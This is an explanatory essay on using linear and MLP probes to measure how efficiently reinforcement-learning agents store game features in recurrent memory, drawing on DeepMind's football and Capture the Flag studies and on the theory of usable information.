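# Linear versus MLP probes as a test of representational efficiency in reinforcement-learning agents

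## What a probe on an agent's memory measures

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to test whether some fact can be read from them. For a game-playing agent, the activations are usually the agent's memory, and the fact is a game feature, which is anything about the game that has a definite answer at every moment, such as whether the agent is the player closest to the ball. Researchers often fit two probes for the same feature. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, while an MLP probe (a multilayer perceptron, which is a small neural network) can also combine them in nonlinear ways. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021) calls an agent's representation of a feature efficient if the linear probe does as well as the MLP probe.

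### The agent and its memory

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each timestep, the agent receives an observation, takes an action and collects a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's parameters to increase the total reward over an episode, such as one game. The agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does based on what it has observed. Nobody tells the agent which facts about the game matter. If its network comes to keep track of the ball or the opponents, it does so as a by-product of training for reward, so researchers have to examine the network to find out what it tracks.

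Most games show the agent only part of what is going on. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, give the example of Pong, where a single screen shows the ball's position but not its speed or direction, which the agent needs to place the paddle. One remedy is to feed the network the last few screens together, but this fails when the agent needs information from earlier screens. Hausknecht and Stone instead gave the network a memory by replacing one layer of a standard Atari-playing network with an LSTM (long short-term memory, a type of layer that carries numbers forward from one timestep to the next). They then ran it on a version of Pong that blanked each screen with probability one half. The agent still played well while seeing one screen at a time, and single units in the LSTM responded to events such as the ball bouncing off a paddle.

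The numbers carried forward are the recurrent state. Writing xₜ for the processed observation at time t and hₜ for the recurrent state, the agent runs two steps over and over:

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ)

F is the learned update of the memory. The policy head, π, turns the recurrent state into a probability for each action, and the agent draws its action aₜ from those probabilities. In an agent built this way, anything from earlier in the game that affects the next action has to pass through hₜ, which makes hₜ the natural place to put a probe. (An LSTM in fact carries two vectors, a cell state and an output, often called the hidden state. Some studies probe one and some the other.)

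OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019, has 84% of its roughly 159 million parameters in an LSTM of 4,096 units. Each team in Dota 2 sees only the part of the map near its own units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) defines the policy as a function from the whole history of observations to action probabilities. Fully connected layers project the LSTM's state to the outputs. Hausknecht and Stone's agent has an even simpler readout, a single linear layer that estimates the return for each action.

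Linear probes matter in large part because the policy head that reads an agent's memory can be shallow. A one-layer head can compute any feature that is a weighted sum of the recurrent state. If extracting a feature requires a hidden layer, a one-layer head can't compute it, so the agent must either compute it in the next memory update or leave it unused.

### A probing experiment, step by step

Researchers first let the trained agent play and save its recurrent state at every timestep. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a recurrent agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The study trained its probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000, which used levels from a separate set.

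Next, a short script can label each timestep 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. This works even when the agent cannot observe the feature, because the simulator holds the full state of the game. Labels can also describe the future. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a study of drone navigation, includes the agent's next action and later states of the environment among its targets.

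Then the researcher freezes the agent, so that only the probe's parameters change during fitting. Without the freeze, fitting would also train the agent to make the feature easy to read, changing what the probe is meant to measure. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes of network layers in work on image classifiers, and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the model. Classifiers on word embeddings are a little older; *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces them to 2015.

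Fitting means choosing the probe's parameters to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average over timesteps of

−[z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)]

where z is the label and p is the probability that the probe gives to z = 1. The last step is to score the fitted probe on games that played no part in the fitting. A probe with thousands of weights can fit coincidences in its training data, and only new games expose that. The drone study fits its probes on 250 random seeds and scores them on 250 different ones.

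When a feature is a quantity rather than a yes-or-no fact, the probe is a regression. The drone study puts all targets on a common scale and reports 1 − RMSE², where RMSE is the root-mean-square error. If the rescaling gives each target a variance of 1, this score is the share of the variance that the probe explains, which is 1 for perfect decoding and 0 for always guessing the mean.

Belinkov points out that a probing score depends on the probe, the probing data, the model, and the model's training data. These are especially hard to separate for a game-playing agent, because the agent's own play generates the probing data. The Sokoban study collected new datasets for each training checkpoint it examined, since the features being probed depend on how the agent behaves. A difference in score between two checkpoints may therefore come partly from differences in the games played, as well as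 in the agent's memory. Comparing two probes on one frozen agent and one dataset avoids this problem.

### The two probes as formulas

The usual linear probe for a yes-or-no feature is logistic regression:

p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here w holds one weight per unit of the recurrent state, b is a constant, and σ maps the sum w · h + b to a value between 0 and 1. The prediction is "yes" when p is above one half, which happens when w · h + b is positive. The boundary between "yes" and "no" is therefore a flat surface in the space of possible states (a straight line if there are only two units). For features with more than two possible values, Alain and Bengio use softmax(Wh + b), where W has a row of weights for each value.

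An MLP probe with one hidden layer is

p = σ(w₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂), with ReLU(s) = max(0, s)

Each hidden unit takes its own weighted sum of the state and sets it to zero if it is negative. The output is a logistic regression on the hidden units, so the boundary can bend. Grosse warns in the lecture notes *Multilayer Perceptrons* that people count layers differently, so a network with one hidden layer may be called a one-layer, two-layer or three-layer network. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which studies a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, uses a "2-layer MLP" probe with one hidden layer. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), which studies a recurrent puzzle-solving network, the two-layer MLP has two hidden layers, of 512 and 256 units.

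MLP probes are much larger than linear probes. On a recurrent state of 4,096 numbers, logistic regression has 4,097 parameters, while an MLP with a single hidden layer of 512 units has about 2.1 million. This difference affects probe capacity, the range of relations between states and labels that a probe can fit, including arbitrary ones.

### Balanced accuracy and AUC

Plain accuracy misleads when a feature is rare. If the agent is shooting in 2% of timesteps, a probe that always answers "no" is right 98% of the time. Balanced accuracy removes this reward for guessing the common answer. As scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.balanced accuracy score* defines it, it is the average of the recall on each class, where recall is the share of a class's cases that the classifier gets right:

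balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of positives marked "yes" + share of negatives marked "no")

Under balanced accuracy, the probe that always predicts "no" scores ½ × (0 + 1) = 0.5, the same as a coin toss. A probe can still score well when most of its "yes" predictions are wrong. For example, a probe that detects 80% of shots and raises a false alarm on 10% of other timesteps has a balanced accuracy of 0.85, but when shots occur at 2% of timesteps, only about one in seven of its "yes" predictions is correct.

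AUC, the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, takes every threshold into account instead of fixing it at one half. The curve plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly flagged at each threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Chance performance is again 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

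Balanced accuracy and AUC can differ widely. Suppose a logistic regression on a rare feature never gives a probability above 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, it never predicts that the feature is present, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, but it may still rank the cases well enough for an AUC of 0.9. The usual fix is to weight the two classes equally during fitting or to move the threshold. If a researcher does this for only one probe, the difference between the two probes' scores will partly reflect that adjustment.

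### Two units that a linear probe cannot combine

Suppose two units of a recurrent state, u and v, each take the value +1 or −1 at random and independently. Unit u records which half of the pitch the ball is in, and v records which half the agent is in. The feature being probed, "the ball and the agent are in the same half", is true exactly when u and v are equal, so the two units contain all the information needed to determine it.

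Logistic regression scores 50% here. Let y = +1 when the units are equal and y = −1 when they differ, so that y = uv. With all weights at zero, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the weight on u is −½ times the average of y·u. But y·u = u²v = v, which averages to zero. The slope for v is zero by the same argument, and the slope for the constant is zero because uv averages to zero. Fitting a logistic regression is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio note, so a point with zero slope is the best fit. With zero weights, the probe gives p = 0.5 in all four cases.

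A straight line chosen by hand does better. Answering "equal" only when u + v − 1 is positive is right in three of the four cases, or 75%. No line is right in all four, because the weighted sum plus a constant b would have to be positive at (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) and negative at the other two points. Adding the values at the first two points cancels the weights and leaves 2b, so b must be positive. Adding the values at the other two also leaves 2b, so b must be negative, which is a contradiction.

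An MLP with two hidden units, ReLU(u + v) and ReLU(−u − v), solves the problem. Their total is 2 when u and v are equal and 0 when they differ, so p = σ(5 × total − 5) is close to the right answer every time.

| u | v | Equal? | Logistic regression, p | Best line's answer | MLP, p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | 0.5 | yes | 0.993 |
| +1 | −1 | no | 0.5 | no | 0.007 |
| −1 | +1 | no | 0.5 | no | 0.007 |
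| −1 | −1 | yes | 0.5 | no (wrong) | 0.993 |

In a finite sample the four cases are never exactly equally common, so the fitted weights differ slightly from zero. Every p is then slightly above or below one half, and the accuracy can land anywhere from 25% to 75% by chance. AUC avoids this problem. The scores of any linear probe lie symmetrically around b for both classes, so the probe's AUC is exactly 0.5, even when its accuracy is 75%. Fitting an MLP is a non-convex problem, and training can stall at a poor solution, so a low MLP score does not prove that the information is missing.

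If a third unit in the state stores the product uv, it adds no information beyond u and v, but logistic regression can now read the feature with a single weight. Alain and Bengio make the same point by comparing a picture of a lion with a hex dump of the image file. The dump contains at least as much information, but a person could not quickly recognize the lion from it. They also measured the effect in ResNet-50, an image classifier. Later layers cannot add information about the image, yet the error of a linear probe fell from 94% after the first of the network's 16 residual blocks to 31% after the last.

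### When the two probes score alike

The linear–MLP gap is the MLP probe's held-out score minus the linear probe's, for the same feature and the same activations. In the two-unit example the gap is 50 points, which correctly indicates that the state holds what is needed to compute the feature but not the feature itself. People still take a gap near zero as a sign of representational efficiency. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* found that MLP probes gained less than 1% on average over linear ones across six Sudoku variables, and concluded that those variables are "predominantly linearly accessible". The MLP probe did better than the linear one on some of the study's maze variables.

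If the linear and MLP probes both score high, the feature is linearly available, meaning that a weighted sum predicts it well in new games. A small gap between the scores isn't enough to show this, because both probes could score 0.55, in which case neither has found much. Even two high scores don't show whether the agent uses the feature. Belinkov's main criticism of probing is that the probe and the model are trained separately, so a probe can find information that plays no part in what the model does. For example, a policy head could give zero weight to the direction that the linear probe found without changing either probe's score.

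## The football study that named representational efficiency

The football study took half of its method, the linear probes, from earlier work at DeepMind. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) used linear probes to find out what an agent remembers while it plays Capture the Flag. They fitted no MLP probes, so their study shows only what linear probes can decode.

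### Linear probes on a Capture the Flag agent

The game is a modified version of Quake III Arena, a first-person video game. Two teams of two play for five minutes on a randomly generated map. A player scores by carrying the opponents' flag back to its own base while its own flag is safe there. If an opponent tags the carrier, the flag drops and lies stray until another player touches it. The agent sees only the pixels of its own screen, so it often has to remember or infer where the flags are. Its recurrent state comes from two LSTMs, one that updates at every timestep and one that updates every few timesteps, and the probes read both. (The agent can also write to a separate external memory, which the probes left out.)

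Jaderberg and colleagues say that the agent has "knowledge" of a feature if logistic regression on its recurrent state models the feature accurately. They created 200 features by writing 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?", and posing each one at five points in time, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future. They fitted a probe for each feature on 4.5 million game situations, the equivalent of 1,000 full games. They scored the probes with threefold cross-validation, splitting the data by episode into three parts and testing on each part the probes fitted on the other two.

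One of the features was whether both flags were stray. The probe for it reached an AUC of 91% on the full agent, compared with 70% on a baseline agent trained by playing against itself. Probes on copies of the agent saved during training showed that it learned about its own base first, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later about tagging and its teammate. The researchers also probed an untrained network with random weights. Even an untrained network preserves some information from its input, so its score is a useful comparison for a trained agent's.

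Without an MLP probe for comparison, we can't tell whether the baseline agent's 70% means that its memory lacks the information or that a linear probe can't extract it. The definition of knowledge also sets no threshold for "accurately", so it can rank features by how well the agent knows them but gives no definite list of what the agent knows.

### The football agents

Liu and colleagues, also at DeepMind, repeated this analysis on a different game and added the MLP. Their agents play two-against-two football with simulated human bodies. Every 30 milliseconds of simulated time, an agent sets a target position for each of 56 joints. It observes its own joint angles and velocities, along with the ball, the goalposts and the other players. The positions of these objects are egocentric (measured from the agent's own location and heading), and they are enough to work out exactly where the ball,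 the goalposts and the edges of the pitch are. The agent observes only the hands, feet and pelvis of each other player.

Training had three stages. The researchers first built a low-level movement controller from about 105 minutes of motion capture of human footballers. They then trained agents on four drills: following a moving target, dribbling, shooting, and kicking the ball to a target. In the last stage, populations of 16 agents played matches against one another for 80 billion timesteps, or about six weeks. Agents earned reward for goals, for sending the ball towards the opponents' goal, and for moving towards the ball when they were their team's closest player to it.

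The agent's observations pass through several small MLPs and an attention layer, which pools information about the other players, and then into an LSTM. The agent draws 60 numbers from the LSTM's output that represent a motor intention, and the fixed low-level controller turns them into joint movements. Probes on the LSTM therefore read the agent's memory where it decides what to do, before the controller determines how the body moves. The controller also receives the body readings directly, so information about the agent's own posture does not have to pass through the LSTM to reach it.

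The probing results discussed below come from the preprint that Liu and colleagues posted on 25 May 2021. A journal version appeared in *Science Robotics* in 2022, and its analysis may differ from the preprint's. DeepMind's accompanying blog post, *From motor control to embodied intelligence*, does not discuss the probes.

### What the three classifiers compare

The researchers recorded 512 games, which came to about 750,000 timesteps, and sampled 500,000 of these. For each game feature they fitted three classifiers:

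- logistic regression on the agent's raw observations, with five consecutive observations joined together so that the classifier could estimate velocities and had a short memory of its own;
- logistic regression on the LSTM state;
- a two-layer MLP on the LSTM state.

They split the timesteps at random into training and test sets, measured balanced accuracy with threefold cross-validation, and repeated this five times with new random splits. They then used a two-sided t-test to compare the linear and MLP probes on the LSTM state. Splitting by timestep can put neighbouring moments of one game into both sets, which may raise the scores. Jaderberg and colleagues had avoided this by keeping whole games together. The study does not give the width of the MLP or the size of the LSTM, so readers can't work out the MLP probe's capacity.

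Comparing the two logistic regressions shows how the agent's network transforms its observations. Liu and colleagues say that the agent's representation emphasises a feature if it is easier to read from the LSTM state than from the raw observations, and de-emphasises it if it is harder to read. They describe three patterns. Whether the agent itself is on the ground is easy to read from the observations (0.98) and stays easy in the LSTM (0.99). Whether the teammate has fallen becomes harder to read, going from 0.87 to 0.79. Most features become easier to read, such as whether the agent is the closest player to the ball, which rises from 0.65 to 0.88.

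A rise of this kind doesn't mean that the LSTM contains information that the observations lack. Take the feature "ball in away half". Write b for the position of the ball, and g₁ and g₂ for the positions of the away goal and the home goal, all in the agent's egocentric coordinates. The ball is in the away half when it is nearer to the away goal than to the home goal:

|b − g₁|² < |b − g₂|²

The |b|² terms cancel when both sides are multiplied out, which leaves

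2b · (g₁ − g₂) > |g₁|² − |g₂|²

Every term is a product of two observed quantities. Logistic regression can't multiply its inputs together, so it scores only 0.63 on the raw observations, even though they fully determine the answer. It scores 0.80 on the LSTM state, evidently because the encoders and the LSTM have already done part of the multiplication.

The study lacks a fourth classifier, an MLP on the raw observations, which would estimate how much of each feature the last five observations contain in any form an MLP can use. With it, a reader could tell whether a feature is easier to read from the LSTM because the network rearranged what the agent currently sees or because it retained information from earlier in the game. "Ball in away half" requires only rearrangement, but the baseline can't distinguish the two explanations for features that depend on partly hidden players or earlier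 events.

Liu and colleagues measure representational efficiency by comparing linear and MLP probes on the LSTM state. In their appendix, they explain that they want to know whether the agent stores features so that "the policy head has easy access" to them when it chooses an action. Using the gap between the probes' performance for this purpose assumes that the policy head reads the LSTM state roughly as a linear probe does, which is a separate question.

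### Four features in the main text, 39 in the appendix

The main text reports t-test p-values for four features: the agent is on the ground (0.90), the agent is closest to the ball (0.55), the teammate is closest to the ball (0.97), and shooting (0.09). All four are above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the probes did not differ significantly on any of these features. From this, Liu and colleagues conclude that the representation "provides access to most information via a simple linear decoding scheme".

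The appendix has the full results, and they are more mixed. The text speaks of 44 features, but the table lists 39. Asterisks mark the features on which the two probes differ significantly. There are 16 of these, and the MLP does better on every one. The other 23 have no asterisk, which the study takes to mean that the linear probe does as well as the MLP. (Two of the 23 have a dot beside them, which the study does not explain.)

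The average gap across all 39 features is 0.03. The largest is 0.09, for dribbling, where the linear probe scores 0.65 and the MLP 0.74. The MLP scores higher on 34 features, the probes tie on four, and the linear probe is ahead by 0.01 on one. The four features in the main text have gaps of 0.00 or 0.01, so they are among the most favourable in the table. According to its caption, the main-text figure also covers dribbling, but the sentence with the p-values omits it.

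The overall conclusion still holds reasonably well if "most information" is read loosely. On average, balanced accuracy is 0.69 for logistic regression on the raw observations, 0.80 for logistic regression on the LSTM state, and 0.83 for the MLP on the LSTM state. The linear probe's gain over the chance level of 0.5 is about nine-tenths of the MLP's. Moving from raw observations to the LSTM state improves accuracy about four times as much as moving from the linear probe to the MLP. Balanced accuracy is not a measure of information, and the MLP may itself miss a good deal, but these averages suggest that the agent's network has made many features easier for a simple readout to use. The table does not support the stronger claim that the linear probe matches the MLP in general.

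The features fall into natural groups, and the size of the gap varies between them. The averages below come from the scores in the appendix, and the gaps were computed before rounding.

| Type of feature | Features | With asterisk | Linear, raw | Linear, LSTM | MLP, LSTM | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A player is near or nearest to the ball | 6 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.003 |
| A player is on the ground | 3 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.010 |
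| The ball or a player is within 2 m of a goal | 8 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.035 |
| A player is the nearest to a goal | 6 | 4 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.035 |
| The ball or a player is in a given half | 8 | 5 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.036 |
| Kicks, passes and interceptions | 8 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.039 |

The linear probe matches the MLP almost exactly on who is near the ball. These features also show some of the largest improvements over the raw observations. The reward may explain this. The agent was rewarded for moving towards the ball only when it was its team's closest player, so whether it was closest directly affected what it should do next. When the researchers broke down the agent's estimate of future reward during one passage of play, this reward was the largest component overall. A player's position on the pitch affects reward less directly, and the MLP usually predicts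 it better than the linear probe does. The researchers did not test this explanation, and a feature's geometry may also matter.

The asterisks don't reliably indicate the size of a gap. Of the ten features with a gap of 0.03, four have asterisks. "Ball close to away goal" has two asterisks for a gap of 0.02 because its scores barely varied between repeats. "Teammate intercepting the ball" has a larger gap, 0.04, but no asterisks, because its scores had standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.13. An asterisk therefore depends on how consistent the difference was as well as its size, and a missing asterisk may only mean that the scores were too noisy to show a difference.

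The 39 features also overlap, so they are not 39 separate pieces of evidence. "Ball in home half" is essentially "ball in away half" with yes and no swapped, and balanced accuracy treats the two classes alike, so the two rows should agree. They nearly do, with scores of 0.79 and 0.80 for the linear probe and 0.84 and 0.83 for the MLP. However, the gaps between the probes are 0.05 and 0.03, which gives a rough idea of how far a gap can move for no real reason. The table also has three versions of passing, for passes of at least 5, 10 and 15 metres. A count such as "23 out of 39" therefore depends partly on how many variants of each question the researchers included.

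### The same gap at very different levels

In the grouped averages, the features for being within 2 metres of a goal and for being the nearest player to a goal have the same gap, 0.035, but the linear probe scores 0.92 on the first group and 0.65 on the second. The contrast is sharper for individual features.

| Feature | Linear, raw | Linear, LSTM | MLP, LSTM | Gap | Asterisk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
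| Agent on the ground | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | no |
| Agent closest to ball | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.00 | no |
| Opponent closest to home goal | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.00 | no |
| Opponent on the ground | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 | no |
| Ball close to away goal | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.02 | yes |
| Opponent close to home goal | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.06 | yes |
| Dribbling | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.09 | yes |

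Both probes score 0.64 on "opponent closest to home goal". The gap is zero, so the study's criterion counts the representation as efficient, but neither probe detects the feature reliably. It therefore seems strange to say that the policy head has easy access to it. "Ball close to away goal" gets an asterisk, which marks it as less than efficient, even though a linear probe scores 0.96 on it. This second feature would be much more useful to a designer building a simple monitor on top of the agent's memory.

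"Opponent on the ground" is a stronger case, because the raw-observation baseline shows that the information was available to the agent. Logistic regression gets 0.85 from five observations but only 0.68 from the LSTM state, losing about half of its lead over chance. The MLP recovers almost none of the loss. The gap of 0.01 could mean that the LSTM state no longer contains the information, or that it contains it in a form this MLP can't decode. Liu and colleagues suggest that a feature which becomes harder to decode may matter less to the agent's behaviour. Alternatively, the attention layer may lose details about individual players when it pools the other players together. The probe results can't distinguish between these explanations.

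Only two other features are easier to read from the raw observations than from the LSTM state. The score for "teammate on the ground" drops from 0.87 to 0.79, and the score for "teammate intercepting the ball" drops from 0.75 to 0.69, though the second feature's scores are so noisy that its drop may be due to chance.

Among the 23 features without an asterisk, the linear probe on the LSTM reaches 0.90 on six and stays below 0.80 on nine. Both probes score below 0.70 on three of those nine. A low score doesn't always mean the agent failed to store information it had, because it only partly observes the other players. Some labels may also depend on what happens next. Liu and colleagues describe dribbling and shooting as kicks with different consequences, which memory alone can't fully determine at the moment of contact. On features like these, even a perfect probe would score below 1, however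 much the agent remembered.

On three features, the linear probe's scores also show that the agent's memory represents the agent itself best, then its teammate, then its opponents. In that order, the scores are 0.88, 0.84 and 0.80 for being the closest player to the ball, 0.92, 0.87 and 0.82 for being within 2 metres of the ball, and 0.99, 0.79 and 0.68 for being on the ground. The corresponding gaps between the linear and MLP probes are all between −0.01 and 0.02 and do not show this order.

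A separate experiment in the study suggests that the difference between teammates and opponents also appears in the agent's behaviour. The researchers moved one object to a random place on the pitch and measured how much the agent's distribution over actions changed. By the end of training, moving the ball changed it a little under five times as much as moving the teammate, and ten times as much as moving either opponent. The teammate's position therefore had roughly twice the influence of an opponent's. This result is only loosely connected to the probes, because the researchers measured it on the first timestep of a game, with the LSTM in a random initial state. It concerns the agent's response to what it sees and is weak evidence about what it remembers.

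### Single units and future events

Both DeepMind studies also tried a simpler readout than logistic regression, a threshold on one unit of the recurrent state. This is a linear probe in which every weight except one is zero, so any feature it reads well is linearly available. For each feature, Jaderberg and colleagues used a single-split decision tree to pick the most useful unit, and called the unit "distinctly selective" if the resulting rule was more than 97% accurate over 100 games. They found four such units in the full agent and two in the self-play baseline. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), the version of the study published in *Science*, gives as examples one unit that activates when an opponent takes the agent's flag and another that activates when the teammate holds a flag. Knowledge of this kind was spread over many units after 45,000 training games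 and was concentrated in one by about 200,000. The 97% criterion uses plain accuracy, so a unit could meet it easily for a very rare feature.

Liu and colleagues likewise found several units in the football agent that separate game situations well by themselves, including one for shooting and one for the agent being on the ground. The linear and MLP probes nearly tie on both features. A linear probe can read a feature from a single unit or from a weighted sum over hundreds of units, and the linear–MLP gap would be the same in either case. The gap therefore can't show whether the agent encodes a feature in one unit or spreads it across its memory.

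The football study also plotted the LSTM states with t-SNE, a method that maps high-dimensional points onto a page while keeping similar points close together. Dribbling and shooting formed separate clusters, and Liu and colleagues infer that the agent can tell the two apart. Yet dribbling is the feature with the largest gap, and a linear probe detects it barely better from the LSTM than from the raw observations. These results are compatible because telling dribbling from shooting is a narrower task than telling dribbling from everything else that happens in a match, and because t-SNE can separate groups that no flat boundary separates.

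Finally, the researchers used linear probes on the LSTM state to predict future features of the game. They did this for five agents from their best population, with Elo ratings (a measure of playing strength computed from match results) between 800 and 1250. They repeated it with the three best agents from each of four populations trained under different conditions. In both comparisons, the probes made better predictions from the LSTM states of stronger agents. This fits the idea that good players anticipate the game, but the samples are small and, as with the Sokoban checkpoints, part of the difference may come from the games the agents played. For example, in two of the three training runs without the practice drills, the agents never learned to run and crossed the pitch by rolling along the ground.

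## What a linear–MLP gap means mathematically

In the two-unit example, the state determined the feature completely, yet logistic regression did no better than chance. Mutual information measures how much information a state contains about a feature, and a newer variant, usable information, measures how much of that a given type of probe can use. The linear–MLP gap compares usable information for the two types of probe, so we can learn little from it about how much information the state contains in total.

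### Information in the state

Let Y be a game feature and h the recurrent state. Entropy measures the uncertainty about Y in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

A yes-or-no feature that is true half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that is true in 2% of timesteps has 0.14 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y | h) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows h. Mutual information is the difference:

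I(h; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | h)

In the two-unit example it is 1 bit, the most it can be for a yes-or-no feature.

Mutual information ignores how hard the feature is to recover. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the sender's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are almost useless to anyone else.

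No probe can find more information about the game than the state holds. Fitting teaches the probe how states and labels relate in general, but its only input from a new game is h. Suppose the true probability of label y in state h is P(y | h) and the probe gives q(y | h). The probe's average cross-entropy on new games is then

average of −log₂ q(Y | h) = H(Y | h) + average of KL(P ‖ q)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. The cross-entropy therefore can't fall below H(Y | h), except by chance in a finite test set or because test data leaked into the fitting.

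The same limit applies one step earlier. The agent computes its state from what it has observed and done, so the state can't contain more information about the game than that history does. This is an instance of the data processing inequality, under which computing on data can't increase its mutual information with anything else.

An unlimited probe would therefore be a poor tool for studying an agent's memory. If it could decode a feature from the LSTM, it could also decode that feature from the full history of observations, so it would never show that the network had made a feature easier to read. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, report that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from retinal activity, but that wouldn't mean the retina recognises objects.

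### Information that a probe can use

Xu and colleagues measure information relative to a predictive family V, which is the set of predictors that someone is allowed to use. The family could be all logistic regressions on the state, or all MLPs of a certain size. They define

H_V(Y | h) = the lowest average of −log₂ q(Y | h) that any q in V can reach

H_V(Y) = the same, for predictors that receive no input

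I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

The last quantity is the usable information, or V-information. Its definition requires V to include predictors whose output does not depend on the input, so usable information is never negative. Logistic regression and MLPs meet this condition because setting their weights to zero makes their output constant.

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. For the probes discussed here, a smaller V gives the same usable information or less. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* points out that a state that encodes a feature in a highly nonlinear form can have high total information but low usable information. In the extreme case of the two-unit state, mutual information with the feature is 1 bit, but usable information for logistic regression is 0 bits. The two-hidden-unit MLP gets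 0.99 bits, and it would approach 1 bit with larger output weights.

Adding the third unit, uv, raises the usable information for logistic regression from 0 bits to 1 and leaves the mutual information at 1. Computation can therefore increase usable information, though not mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is consistent with the data processing inequality because the computation creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. Decrypting a message does the same, and the football agent's network does too, at least in part.

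Suppose a feature is a quantity, and each predictor in V outputs a bell curve of fixed width, centred on a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Xu and colleagues prove that the usable information is then the variance of the target multiplied by R², the share of that variance that linear regression explains. The score 1 − RMSE² in the drone-navigation study therefore estimates usable information for its linear probes, provided the rescaled targets have a variance of 1.

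### The gap as a difference between two families

Write L for the family of logistic regressions and M for the family of MLP probes. With no input, both can output any constant probability, so H_L(Y) and H_M(Y) both equal H(Y). These terms cancel, and the gap in bits is the difference between the two best cross-entropies:

I_M(h → Y) − I_L(h → Y) = H_L(Y | h) − H_M(Y | h)

An MLP with two hidden units can represent any logistic regression, because w · h = ReLU(w · h) − ReLU(−w · h). The true gap in bits therefore can't be negative. When a study reports a negative gap, as the football study does for one feature, the cause must be imperfect fitting, a finite sample or the choice of score.

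The total uncertainty about a feature splits into four parts:

H(Y) = I_L + (I_M − I_L) + (I − I_M) + H(Y | h)

The first part is what a linear probe can use, the second is the gap, the third is information that the state holds but this MLP can't use, and the fourth is uncertainty that no probe could remove. The two probes measure the first two parts, but only the sum of the last two. When both probes score 0.64, as they do for one football feature, the gap is zero and most of the uncertainty lies in the last two parts. A larger MLP might reduce the third part, but reducing the fourth would require changing the agent or its memory.

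Xu and colleagues also bound the error of an estimate of usable information from N independent samples. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error is at most

4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

B is a limit on the size of the log-probabilities. R is the Rademacher complexity of the family, which measures how well its members can fit random noise and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. R is at least as large for the MLP family as for the logistic regressions it contains, so the guarantee is weaker for the MLP's term in the gap. Neighbouring timesteps of a game are far from independent, so 500,000 timesteps give less certainty than the formula implies.

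Most studies report accuracy or AUC instead of bits, but a linear probe and an MLP can have the same accuracy and still differ in bits. Suppose u and v are again independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. When v = +1, the feature always matches the sign of u. When v = −1, it matches only 60% of the time. The best guess is the sign of u in either case, so both probes are right 80% of the time. Logistic regression can't make its confidence in u depend on v, so it gives its guess a probability of 0.8 every time and gets 0.28 bits. An MLP can give the same guess a probability of 1 when v = +1 and 0.6 when v = −1, which gets it 0.51 bits. Comparing accuracies would miss the information in v about how reliably u predicts the feature.

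### What reads the recurrent state

The definition of usable information leaves open which family of probes to choose. The usual argument for linear probes is that they resemble whatever part of the system uses the activations next. This argument is older than probes on neural networks. Neuroscientists often call information in a brain area "explicit" if a weighted sum of the neurons' activity can extract it. Ivanova and colleagues cite several neuroscience papers, including one by Kamitani and Tong from 2005, that use only linear decoders because these best represent how the next brain area would use the signal. They also point out that many computations in a neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs, are nonlinear, so the next area may be able to use more than a linear decoder finds. Most layer-to-layer steps in artificial networks are nonlinear too.

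Whether the argument fits the football agent, as Liu and colleagues assume, depends on what lies between the LSTM and the action.

In the Capture the Flag agent, Jaderberg and colleagues describe the path as follows:

1. A linear map turns the output of the faster LSTM into the means and standard deviations of a set of Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions.
2. The agent draws a random vector z from these distributions.
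3. Further nonlinear transformations turn z into action probabilities.

The policy head is linear only at the start. If u and v both pass through the linear map, the later layers can compute uv, so the agent can act on a feature that a linear probe on the LSTM can't read at all.

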